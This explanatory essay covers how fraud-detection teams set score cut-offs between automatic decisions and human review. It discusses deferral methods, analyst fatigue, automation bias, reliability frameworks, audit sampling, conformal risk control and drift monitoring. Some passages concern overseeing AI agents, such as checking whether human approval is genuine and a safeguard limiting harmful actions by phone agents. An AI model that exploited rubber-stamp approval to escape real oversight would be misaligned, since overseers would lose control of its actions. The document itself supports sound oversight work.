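Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training in practice. It produces a specialised classifier that is weakest on the cases it normally hands to analysts, and the classifier has to decide those cases itself when analysts are absent. The objection is strong for any team that adjusts its cut-offs as the queue changes, because the software then takes over hard cases when there are most of them. Training the parts separately gives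 up some accuracy in theory but leaves a classifier the team can use when analysts are unavailable.

### Sharing cases among several reviewers

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also account for the limits on each analyst's time. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, a rule that judges each case separately sends that analyst the whole queue. Sending cases to the next-best analyst once the best one is full works better, but can still cause avoidable errors. Suppose two analysts can take one case each. The first has a 95% chance of being right about case X and a 90% chance of being right about case Y, while the second has chances of 90% and 60%. Giving X to the first analyst and Y to the second produces an average of 1.55 correct decisions, while swapping the cases produces 1.80.

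Their system therefore assigns a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, weighted by cost, while keeping every analyst within their daily limit. Managers can change the limits each day without retraining anything. The system is trained on ordinary work records, in which only one analyst has judged each case. Earlier methods for several experts required all of them to have judged every training case.

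The researchers tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts. In one scenario, errors cost 3.4 units per 100 alerts with the system, compared with 3.63 with an earlier deferral method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone. Across all six scenarios, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

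The gain depended on how well the system could predict the analysts' mistakes. In scenarios where wrongly rejecting an applicant was treated as much less serious than missing a fraud, its predictions of who would be right were worse than chance, and in one of them it did no better than random assignment. The simulated analysts' errors followed a formula that the researchers chose, and real analysts' errors may be harder to learn.

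Assigning cases by skill can make good analysts look bad to a manager who compares error rates, because giving the best analyst the hardest cases raises that analyst's error rate. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data for retraining.

### Reviewers who tire or change

Most deferral methods assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant through the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't separate fatigue from other differences between those times. Among people who had labelled simple photographs online,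 Mou and colleagues also found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Because the researchers were looking for people who had declined, the nine cases give little idea of how common this is.

A fall of 11 percentage points would change which cases the company should review. If its analysts wrongly stopped 16% of good cases instead of 5%, reviewing a band C case would cost $112, including remaining errors, while approving it costs $100. Band D would still be worth reviewing, at $148 per case compared with $300 for blocking. A tired team should therefore concentrate on band D.

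In 2026, two groups built deferral systems that make this kind of adjustment. The system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) counts how many cases a reviewer has handled in the session. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, and then declines towards 70%. Each case adds to the reviewer's fatigue, so sending them an easy case in the morning can lead to a mistake on a hard one later. The system learns from repeated simulated sessions which cases to send to the reviewer, while keeping the total number of reviews within set bounds.

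Mou and colleagues assume no particular curve. Their system tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right and sends that reviewer fewer cases after a run of mistakes. This can detect changes that a count of cases would miss, such as a recovery after lunch. But it needs prompt feedback, and a fraud team may not learn for weeks that a payment it released was fraudulent. Feedback also comes only from cases the reviewer handled, so if the system sends a reviewer almost nothing after a bad run, it has little evidence of any improvement.

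Both groups report higher accuracy than with methods that ignore changes over time, but both tested their systems on simulated reviewers. Mou and colleagues based some of theirs on the accuracy curves of real photo labellers. The benefit for a working team is still unknown. Neither group compared its system with shorter shifts or more breaks, which might achieve as much.

### When one kind of case fills the queue

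Cut-offs also determine the mix of cases that reviewers see. Fraud makes up 3.21% of the company's cases but 29% of the 400 that it reviews. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues found in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) that learned deferral can change the mix even more. With one method, making a class rarer in a hate-speech classifier's training data raised that class's share of the deferred posts from about 47% to 92%.

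They then tested how such a mix affects people. They recruited 300 participants online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without being told whether their answers were right. The two kinds were equally common for some participants, while one kind made up 90% of the pictures for others. The pictures came from the same two pools in every group, so the groups differed only in the proportions.

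People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most of the pictures were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare, although the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Accuracy stayed level over the 150 pictures, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and 65–66% with the uneven ones, but the mix had no significant overall effect in the researchers' statistical model. This is probably because the model gives both kinds of galaxy equal weight, while nine in ten pictures in an uneven set were of the kind that people judged worse. For a manager, the drop in accuracy may be the more relevant result.

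Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, the longer the run, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it is a hypothesis that another experiment should test.

Pesenti and colleagues summarise earlier research on visual search that found the opposite: people miss a larger share of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Jeremy Wolfe and others observed this in laboratory tasks and among newly trained airport screeners, and a study of breast screening found it in clinical practice.

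When a team's queue is mostly good cases, the visual-search result predicts that analysts will miss more fraud, while the galaxy result predicts that they will stop more honest customers. Missed fraud seems the greater danger, because professional screeners resemble fraud analysts more closely than online volunteers do, but checking a payment is quite different from searching an image for a weapon. Either way, a team that widens its review band can't assume that its accuracy will stay the same. If the company hired enough analysts to read all of bands C and D, for example, the share of bad cases in the queue would fall from 29% to 19%.

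### When reviewers see the model's answer

People who see a model's answer may rely on it too heavily, which is called automation bias. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and others in which showing people the model's prediction on deferred cases shifted their judgments towards it and affected their accuracy. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues cite decades of research in which people who supervised reliable automation became slow, disengaged and inclined to approve by reflex.

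Combining a person with a model doesn't reliably produce better decisions than the better of the two would make alone. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 studies, in which the combination did worse on average than whichever was better alone. That average covers many kinds of task and ways of presenting the model's answer, so it is a reason to test a particular arrangement but doesn't predict how well it will perform.

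Relying on the model is especially harmful in a review queue, because the queue contains the cases the model handles badly. For band D, the company's best automatic decision is to block, but 60% of those cases are good. An analyst who followed the recommendation to block would turn away 150 good customers a day.

If analysts accept the automatic decision without checking it in half of their reviews and examine the other half as carefully as before, the average loss that a review avoids falls from $205 to $102.50 in band D and from $57.50 to $28.75 in band C. Each review costs $20, so reviewing band C loses money once analysts accept about two-thirds of decisions unchecked.

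### How much depends on the assumed reviewer

Many evaluations of human review assume a success rate for the reviewers without measuring it. Chatrath and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI, tested how much this assumption matters. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), looks for the smallest amount of human review that lets an AI system reach a target reliability. If *k* is the share of cases that the system decides alone, *s* the share of those that it gets right and *h* the reviewers' success rate, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

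$$R=k\,s+(1-k)\,h.$$

The researchers applied the method to 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a cut-off went to a hypothetical reviewer. For each of 31 reliability targets, the researchers chose the cut-offs on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. They then repeated the procedure with different assumptions about the reviewer.

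| Assumed review success | Average share of cases sent to review | Highest target met with some automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 0.85 | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.90 | 53.0% | At least 85% |
| 0.95 | 44.6% | At least 85% |
| 1.00 | 38.9% | At least 85% |

The highest target that the researchers tried was 85%, so the last three rows may understate what was possible.

Assuming weaker reviewers nearly doubled the amount of review, even though the AI systems were the same in every row. A weaker reviewer corrects fewer errors per case, so reaching the same target takes more cases. More review doesn't help when reviewers do no better than the system on the cases they receive. If a system decides 60% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, reviewers with a success rate of 0.90 bring the total to 84%. Reviewers with a success rate of 0.80 leave it at 80%, and sending them more cases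 that the system gets right 80% of the time would not raise it. With an assumed success rate of 0.80, every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target.

Some systems were much more sensitive than others to the assumed rate of review success. For a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 68.8% of cases when review success was 0.80 and 27.2% when it was 1.00. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 5 were 22.4% and 10.4%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate a break-even value, the lowest review success at which a chosen cut-off still passes the test. With cut-offs chosen for a success rate of 0.90, the break-even value was 0.677 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.890 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital could use Sonnet 5 with fairly ordinary reviewers, but Luna's cut-off would fail if reviewers were only slightly worse than assumed.

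In the test, reviewers have the same success rate on every case, however difficult. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases a system sends to review may be unusually difficult. Although the company's analysts catch 80% of fraud in every band, their accuracy falls from 93.5% in band C to 89% in band D and 82% in band E. A success rate measured on ordinary cases could therefore be too high for a review queue.

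The company can calculate break-even values for each band in the same way. If analysts wrongly stop 5% of good cases, a $20 review is worthwhile only if they catch at least 34% of the fraud in band D, 43% in band C or 94% in band E. A rough estimate of the catch rate can therefore justify reviewing band D, but the company would need very strong evidence before sending band E to people.

### Telling real review from routine agreement

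Hsu and colleagues propose judging human approval by what people actually do rather than by what the software's settings require. In their scheme for AI agents at financial firms, an agent counts as working under step-by-step human approval only if its logs show that people take time over decisions, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. If people approve almost everything by reflex, the firm should classify the agent as working largely on its own. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme, but its measures suit any review team.

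Review times are the easiest evidence of reviewers' attention to collect. A manager should look at the whole distribution, since a reasonable average can hide many approvals that took a few seconds. Review time alone proves little about attention, because an experienced analyst may recognise an obvious case at once, and a distracted one may leave a case open for ten minutes.

Disagreement rates are more informative when the manager knows what to expect. In band C, where the automatic decision is to approve, analysts who catch 80% of bad cases and wrongly stop 5% of good ones should overrule it 12.5% of the time, or about 19 times in a day's 150 reviews. The chance that such an analyst would stop none of 40 band C cases is only about 1 in 200, so such a run deserves a closer look. In band D, where the automatic decision is to block, analysts should release 65% of cases. A single disagreement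 target for the whole queue would be wrong for both bands, and analysts could meet it by overruling the software at random.

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires cases with known answers. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the company's analysts caught 80 of 100 planted frauds, their true catch rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. That range is narrow enough to confirm that bands C and D are worth reviewing and that band E isn't. The company should spread the planted cases out, perhaps five a day for 20 days, because a sudden batch would change the mix of the queue and might change how the analysts work. The planted frauds also have to be as hard to spot as real ones in the same band, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

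Planted frauds don't measure how often analysts block good customers, and what happens after a decision is weak evidence of it too. A cardholder eventually complains about a released fraud, but a blocked customer may just shop elsewhere. The company could have a second analyst judge a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing the first decision, and investigate the disagreements.

The company could test whether the model's answer sways its analysts by hiding the score and recommended action in a random selection of reviews. If analysts catch 80% of planted frauds without them and 60% with them, showing them does harm. If analysts catch more with them, the company should keep showing them.

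## Checking the cases that no one reviews

Planted frauds and second opinions test how well analysts judge the cases they receive. At the invented company, the software decides the other 9,600 cases a day without an analyst. When it approves a fraud, the company may find out weeks later or not at all.

### Why the errors stay hidden

Organisations get many of their labels from the cases that people review. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that flags a small, fixed number of transactions each day. Investigators check them, and their findings become labels. Labels also come from outside reports, such as a card issuer's notice that a payment was fraudulent. Tax, de Vries and colleagues describe this source in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), based on their work at the travel site Booking.com.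 Investigations take minutes to days, while outside reports take days to weeks to arrive.

Recall measured only on reviewed cases overstates the share of bad cases that the company stops. If the company's analysts make no mistakes and review the 400 cases where a review saves the most, they stop all 115 bad cases among them, a recall of 100%. Over all cases, the company stops 249 of 321 bad ones, a recall of 78%. The other 72 are frauds that the software approved, so they do not appear in the review records.

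Automatic blocking hides errors too, because nobody learns how a blocked payment would have turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this problem, known as "selective labels", with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe whether the defendant would have come to court. Tax and colleagues mention a common remedy, a control group of transactions that the company always approves. This provides unbiased labels but lets fraud through. If the invented company released 10 of the 150 payments it blocks automatically each day, about nine would be fraudulent, at a cost of about $8,900. An analyst could check the same ten for $200, but the company would get only the analyst's opinion of how each payment would have turned out.

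Late labels make recent performance look better than it is. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the label delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days. If half of all disputes arrive within 30 days, and the company counts undisputed payments as good, month-old approvals will seem to contain half as much fraud as they do. A wrong occupation code or an overlooked post may never get a label, because nobody has a reason to dispute it.

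### How many cases to audit

An audit is a human check of a random sample of the cases that the software would otherwise decide alone. The sample has to be random because checking only the most suspicious approvals would overstate the error rate, and checking only complaints would miss the errors that no one noticed.

If a share *p* of the approved cases is bad, the chance that *n* audits find no error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

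$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use its approximation, the rule of three. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 1%.

Bands A and B hold 9,000 of the company's cases, of which 27, or 0.3%, are bad. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the company would need to audit about 600 cases and find no bad ones. Its analysts can't review that many in a day, even if they do nothing else. At a rate of 0.3%, 600 cases would include 1.8 bad ones on average, so the chance of finding none is only 16%.

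The company can allow for some errors if it audits more cases. The table assumes that the company uses a tenth of its capacity, 40 reviews a day, for audits.

| Errors allowed | Audits needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.3% | Days at 40 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 16% | 15 |
| 1 | 950 | 22% | 24 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 27% | 32 |
| 4 | 1,830 | 36% | 46 |
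| 8 | 2,890 | 50% | 72 |

Even after ten weeks, the company would have only about a 50% chance of proving that its error rate is below the limit, assuming it really is. This is much easier to prove when the limit is further from the real rate. With a limit of 1%, the company would have about an 80% chance of passing if it audited 780 cases and allowed up to three errors. It has to choose a row of the table before it starts, because an auditor who keeps going until the results look good will pass too often.

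Each audit also takes the place of a band C review, so it really costs the company more than $20.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events when they report none. Audits of rare errors can also flag too many cases. Analysts who catch 80% of fraud and wrongly flag 5% of good cases would flag about 5.2% of the cases in bands A and B, 17 times the true share of fraud, and nearly all the flagged cases would be good. The company should therefore have a second analyst investigate each apparent error, or wait to see whether the customer disputes the payment.

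### Auditing some cases more than others

An organisation can audit risky cases more often, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. If the company audits 1 in 100 band A cases and 1 in 20 band B cases, each error found in band A counts as 100 and each one in band B as 20. On average, 70 audits in band A find 0.07 errors and 100 audits in band B find one, so the weighted total is 7 + 20 = 27 errors, which is the true number. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 0.63% instead of 0.3%.

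Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured how much the weights matter on 284,807 real card transactions. In their simulation, every approved transaction eventually received a label, but only a random 10% of the flagged ones did. Without the weights, recall on the labelled transactions was about 0.43 too low, because it counted every missed fraud but only about a tenth of the caught ones. With the weights, the average error was 0.005. But weighted estimates are unreliable when they rest on few frauds. When they concentrated on recent transactions, which held the equivalent of about 1.7 frauds, the weighted recall was 0.29 too low on average.

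Another method tested was to fill in missing labels with probabilities. A payment scored 0.10 counts as a tenth of a fraud until its label arrives. This works only if the scores are calibrated. With raw scores, one test produced an F1 of 0.947 when the true figure was 0.012, because the estimate in effect used the classifier's own scores to check its decisions. Recalibrating on the labels that had arrived brought the estimate to 0.011. For the company, this method would estimate 20 frauds a day in band B even if there were 60, unless audits had already corrected the scores.

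### When old audits can justify automation today

The software acts on today's cases using audits of past ones. Deng's framework, freshness-constrained audit capacity (FCAC), published in August 2026, checks whether the existing audits are good and recent enough to justify each automatic action. It keeps the familiar approve, review and block regions. The organisation sets separate limits on the share of approved cases that are bad and the share of blocked cases that are good.

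Deng proves that past data alone cannot certify the current error rate. The payments that the software is approving this morning, for example, have no labels yet. The records up to now could be identical whether all of those payments are good or all of them are bad. Any procedure that relies only on the records will make the same decision in both cases, so its guarantee will be false if the payments are all bad. That case is far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how fast the error rate can change.

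FCAC makes that assumption explicit. If *u* is the upper limit calculated from the audits, *g* the largest rise in the error rate that the organisation thinks possible per period, and *t* the average age of the audited cases, the software may act alone only when

$$u+g\,t\le\alpha,$$

where *α* is the permitted error rate. If labels take 30 days to arrive and the company pools 30 days of audits, the average age is 44.5 days. Allowing for a rise of 0.002 percentage points a day uses up 0.089 points of a 0.5% limit. The company then needs about 730 audits without an error instead of 600. If the rate could rise by 0.012 points a day, the allowance alone would exceed the limit and no number of audits would be enough. Pooling audits over a longer time gives a larger sample, but also an older one.

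In each period, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose cases to audit at random, with the same known probability for each.
2. Use only the audit labels that have arrived.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen beforehand, and calculate their average age.
4. Work out the upper limit, making it strict enough to allow for all the cut-offs and dates tested, and add the allowance for age. Accept the cut-off if the sum is within the permitted error rate.
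5. Use the highest accepted cut-off for approval and the lowest for blocking. If there is none for an action, switch that action off.
6. If the two regions overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to analysts, and count the audits as part of their workload.

On the first test day for one set of online payments, FCAC had results from 6,643 audits, 85 of which had found errors (1.28%). The upper limit on the error rate was 1.91%, just within the permitted 2%, so the software approved the 2,777 payments that scored 0.0373 or less. It blocked no payments because it lacked enough evidence to do so. Analysts decided the other 490 payments and audited 308 of the approved ones, a total of 798 reviews for 3,267 payments. A later check against the full labels found that 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

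The next table gives the average results on three datasets. The last column shows the results when the error rate is allowed to rise in each period by 1% of the permitted rate.

| Dataset | Audit rate | Automated, assuming no change | Total human review, assuming no change | Automated, allowing for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 53.0% |
| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 40.5% |
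| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions) | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 73.8% |

The percentages for automation and human review add up to more than 100% because audited cases count towards both. Deng simulated the audits by drawing cases at random from old datasets and revealing their labels after a delay, so the results do not include any real analyst's work or mistakes.

The results also don't show that FCAC makes automation safer than simpler methods. On the card payments, cut-offs fixed once from earlier audits automated 88.6% of cases with 29.1% human review, and the error rate never went over the limit. On the Bitcoin transactions, it went over about a fifth of the time with either method. FCAC's main advantage is that it makes an organisation state how much change it is allowing for. Setting this allowance too low is dangerous. In a stress test where the true error rate was slightly above the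 limit, FCAC wrongly permitted automation up to 4% of the time when the allowance was correct, and up to 61% when it was half what it should have been.

### Too few audits and too many

More auditing gives the software more evidence to act on but takes more of the analysts' time. In a separate comparison on the online payments, Deng varied the audit rate and measured the total workload. The middle columns can be calculated from the totals, since analysts decide every case that isn't automated and audit the automated ones at the given rate.

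| Audit rate | Cases automated | Cases left to analysts | Audits, as a share of all cases | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 23% | 4% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 85% | 15% | 9% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 88% | 12% | 18% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 89% | 11% | 27% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds about five percentage points of auditing and removes about eight points of ordinary review. Beyond 10%, the software is already allowed to decide nearly every case it can, so further audits mostly add work. The best rate depends on the data and on how long the labels are delayed. For the other two datasets, with no label delay, the workload was lowest at a 20% audit rate.

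The invented company's analysts can review only 400 cases a day, so it could not audit at any of these rates. Auditing even 5% of bands A and B would take 450 reviews a day. It couldn't follow step 7 either, because FCAC would send analysts 2,000 more cases a day if the evidence no longer supported approving band B. A company in this position has to decide beforehand what it will do instead, such as delaying some payments or bringing in temporary staff.

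### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error limit

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a cut-off from labelled cases so that the average error stays within a set limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for many kinds of prediction. For automatic approval, an organisation takes *n* labelled cases drawn at random from its whole stream. For each possible lower cut-off *L*, it counts $e(L)$, the bad cases that score below *L*. It then chooses the highest cut-off for which

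$$\frac{e(L)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case, whose label is unknown, as an error. If each of the labelled cases was just as likely to have been the one without a label, the chance that the software wrongly approves the next case is at most *α*.

Suppose the company has labelled a typical day's 10,000 cases and wants to falsely approve at most 0.5% of all cases. Approving bands A and B gives 28/10,001, or 0.28%. Adding band C raises this to 88/10,001, or 0.88%, so the software should approve only A and B.

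Conformal risk control can work with as few as 199 labelled cases for a 0.5% limit, because 1/(199 + 1) is 0.5%. The rule of three requires 600 audits because it gives a stronger guarantee, that a particular cut-off meets the limit with 95% confidence. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the limit holds on average over all the samples the organisation might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a cut-off that exceeds the limit.

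*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. It also assumes that the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the cut-off becomes stricter. The scores need not be calibrated. Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to meet in fraud work because fraudsters change their methods. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as new cases become less like the labelled ones, but that weighting the labelled cases can restore it if the organisation knows how the mix has changed.

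The condition on the loss also limits what the guarantee covers. The method controls generalised risk, which is automatic errors as a share of all cases, including the reviewed ones. Managers usually care more about selective risk, which is the error rate among the automatically decided cases. The two are close for approvals at the company (0.27% and 0.30%) but far apart for blocking. If the software blocks bands E and F, its 16 false blocks are 0.16% of all cases but more than a tenth of the blocked customers.

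*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applies a conformal limit to security alerts and states explicitly that the limit covers wrong automatic decisions as a share of all alerts. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, describes a setting of 0.01 as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula divides by all proposed actions. If the agent carried out only half of the proposed actions, 2% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

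The original method can't control selective risk, the error rate among approved cases, because a stricter cut-off can raise it. If 1,000 approved cases include three errors, all with very low scores, halving the number of approvals leaves all three errors in and doubles the error rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves a guarantee for this case. The guaranteed limit is the target plus a margin that depends on how far the cut-off moves when one labelled case is left out. With 10,000 labelled cases, a target of 0.5% and a cut-off that moves by up to five places in the ranking on average, the limit is about 0.6%.

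Whichever method an organisation uses, Lonkar recommends choosing the cut-off on one set of labelled cases and testing it on another. If the cut-off fails the test, the organisation should not relax the limit. If no cut-off qualifies, it should not approve outputs automatically.

### The documents that lawyers never read

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must find the relevant documents in a collection too large to read. Software often divides the collection into a "review set" for people and a "null set" that nobody reads. *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) cites a 1985 study of legal teams who believed their searches had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%.

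Reviewers can sample the discarded documents to check them directly. If 1,000 documents drawn at random from 100,000 discarded ones contain nothing relevant, then by the rule of three, the full set could still contain up to about 300 relevant documents. If the review set contained 700 relevant documents, recall could be as low as 70%.

Cormack and Grossman propose a different test, in which a reviewer reads random documents from the whole collection until they find ten relevant ones. A separate search, run without knowledge of those ten, then continues until it has found them all. Cormack and Grossman prove that this achieves at least 70% recall with 95% reliability. If the search had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had already found all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. When 1% of documents are relevant, the test requires reading about 1,000 extra documents.

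The company would need only about 310 random reviews to find ten bad cases. But it would then have to lower its cut-off until it caught all ten, and there is a 58% chance that at least one would come from band A or B. If one did, the company would have to review or block thousands more payments a day. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the effort can be out of proportion, and suggest rules that take less work by stopping the search when new relevant documents become rare. These rules have performed well in tests, but there is no proof that they are reliable.

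Many legal teams label one random "control set" of documents and keep checking the software against it until the results are good enough. Stopping when the results look good biases the estimate of recall, so the final check needs fresh documents.

### When to reset the cut-offs

Some changes call for new cut-offs straight away. A new version of the classifier can give the same case a different score, and a change in costs or staffing alters which reviews are worthwhile. Tax and colleagues add that updating a model earlier in the process, a less obvious cause, can also make new cut-offs necessary. If a better login check stops some fraudsters before they reach the payment page, the payment model receives a different mix of cases.

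Changes in the fraud itself are harder to notice. Many financial firms monitor the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each score band with an earlier period:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_k (s_k-r_k)\,\log\frac{s_k}{r_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the current share in band *k* and $r_k$ the earlier one. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, although the figure has little theoretical basis.

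That trigger would not go off if the company's fraud tripled. False approvals would triple too, but the PSI would be only 0.036, because most payments would still be honest and have low scores. The number of cases in the review band would roughly double, so counting them would reveal the problem on the first day.

A monitor that looks only at scores and inputs cannot detect fraud that looks the same as honest business. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into about 590,000 online transactions. A combination of monitors that needed no labels caught every change that affected the inputs, but missed the changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to produce the changes that these monitors missed.

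Once labels are available, recall is a better guide than precision or F1 to whether the classifier has got worse. If fraud triples at the company but looks the same as before, a single cut-off at 0.20 still has a recall of 0.73, while its precision rises from 0.59 to 0.81 even though the classifier is no better. In that case, correcting the scores for the new share of fraud is enough. A fall in recall means that the classifier is missing frauds it used to catch and probably needs retraining. Detecting such a fall takes many bad cases. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, a monitor detected a drop of 0.2 in recall only 19% of the time with about 25 bad cases after the change, and 85% of the time with about 250.

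Labels can also arrive too late to be useful. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the label delay with the time a pattern takes to change. If the delay is twice as long, the labels describe a pattern that has already disappeared. For example, if fraudsters change tactics every month, a company can't set its cut-offs from disputes that take two months. Audits produce less certain labels than disputes, but they can produce them on the same day.

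If 3% of band B were bad instead of the expected 1%, 40 audits a day in that band would find about 30 errors in 25 days rather than 10. With only 400 reviews a day, the company still shouldn't move its cut-offs, because reviews in band C save more. But it would have evidence for hiring more analysts or improving the classifier.

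## In what sense every cut-off is arbitrary

Each day the invented company sends 150 of its 600 band C payments to analysts and approves the other 450, although all 600 have the same score of 0.10. About 45 of the approved payments are fraudulent. If a victim of one of those frauds asked why an analyst had checked a different payment with the same score, the company could only answer that it didn't have enough analysts to check them all.

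Whether a cut-off is arbitrary depends on what the word means, and lawyers, who use it often, do not agree. Wright argues in *Arbitrariness* that no standard definition is possible. Endicott (2014), in a lecture with the same title, defines arbitrariness as "a lack of reason". By that definition, a cut-off is arbitrary if whoever set it had no good reason for the choice, as when an engineer keeps the software's default of 0.5. Critics of cut-offs often make a weaker claim, that good reasons exist but would support a different number equally well. Only this weaker claim could be true of every cut-off, including carefully calculated ones.

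Real scores rarely leave a wide gap, so moving a cut-off usually changes what happens to somebody. The company's six bands are an exception. No payment scores between 0.01 and 0.10, so lower cut-offs of 0.02 and 0.09 lead to the same decisions, and nobody has a reason to mind which one the company uses. Where there is no such gap, there is still no single correct number, because similar cases fall on both sides of any cut-off, deciding how bad each kind of error is involves value judgements, review capacity is a budget decision, and the data are only a sample.

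### Similar cases on either side

Suppose the company had finer scores and enough analysts to use its cost-based cut-offs of 0.02 and 0.96. Approving a payment scored 0.019 would cost $19 on average, approving one scored 0.021 would cost $21, and a review costs $20. Treating either payment the wrong way would therefore lose the company only $1 on average. The loss is similarly small near any cost-based cut-off.

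The choice of action near a cut-off may matter much more to the customer than to the company. At the upper cut-off, an analyst reviews and releases the payment of an honest customer scored 0.959, while the payment of an honest customer scored 0.961 is refused. The company is nearly indifferent between review and refusal only because it averages over all customers with such scores, most of whom are fraudsters.

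### Costs, budgets and samples

The company can measure part of what a false approval costs, such as the refund. It must also put a price on the victim's distress and lost trust, and reasonable people will choose different prices. The table shows what follows from three possible totals if analysts make no mistakes.

| Cost of a false approval | Lower cut-off | Cases a day worth reviewing | Best use of 400 reviews |
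|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.04 | 950 | 250 in D, 100 in E, 50 in C |
| $1,000 | 0.02 | 950 | 250 in D, 150 in C |
| $3,000 | 0.0067 | 2,950 | Any 400 from C and D |

The cut-off changes in every row, but the same 950 cases are worth reviewing in the first two, as they would be for any figure between $200 and $2,000. Above $2,000, band B is also worth reviewing, which adds 2,000 cases a day.

With only 400 reviews to allocate, the company's current plan is the best one if a missed fraud costs anywhere from $750 to $3,000. If it costs as little as $500, the plan wastes only $2,500 a day. Managers who disagree about whether the cost is $1,000 or $3,000 can therefore leave today's cut-offs alone, but they need to settle the question before deciding how many analysts to hire. Even then, the analysts' accuracy may matter more than the disputed cost. If analysts catch 80% of fraud and wrongly stop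 5% of good cases, the lower cut-off for a $3,000 missed fraud is about 0.019, and band B still isn't worth reviewing.

The company must also decide how much weight its customers' interests deserve. If it raised the cost of a false block from $500 to $1,000 to account for the trouble to an honest customer, the best plan would move 100 reviews from band C to band E.

The limit of 400 reviews is also a choice, this time about staffing. It means a payment scored 0.05 would go through without human review, although a larger team would have checked it.

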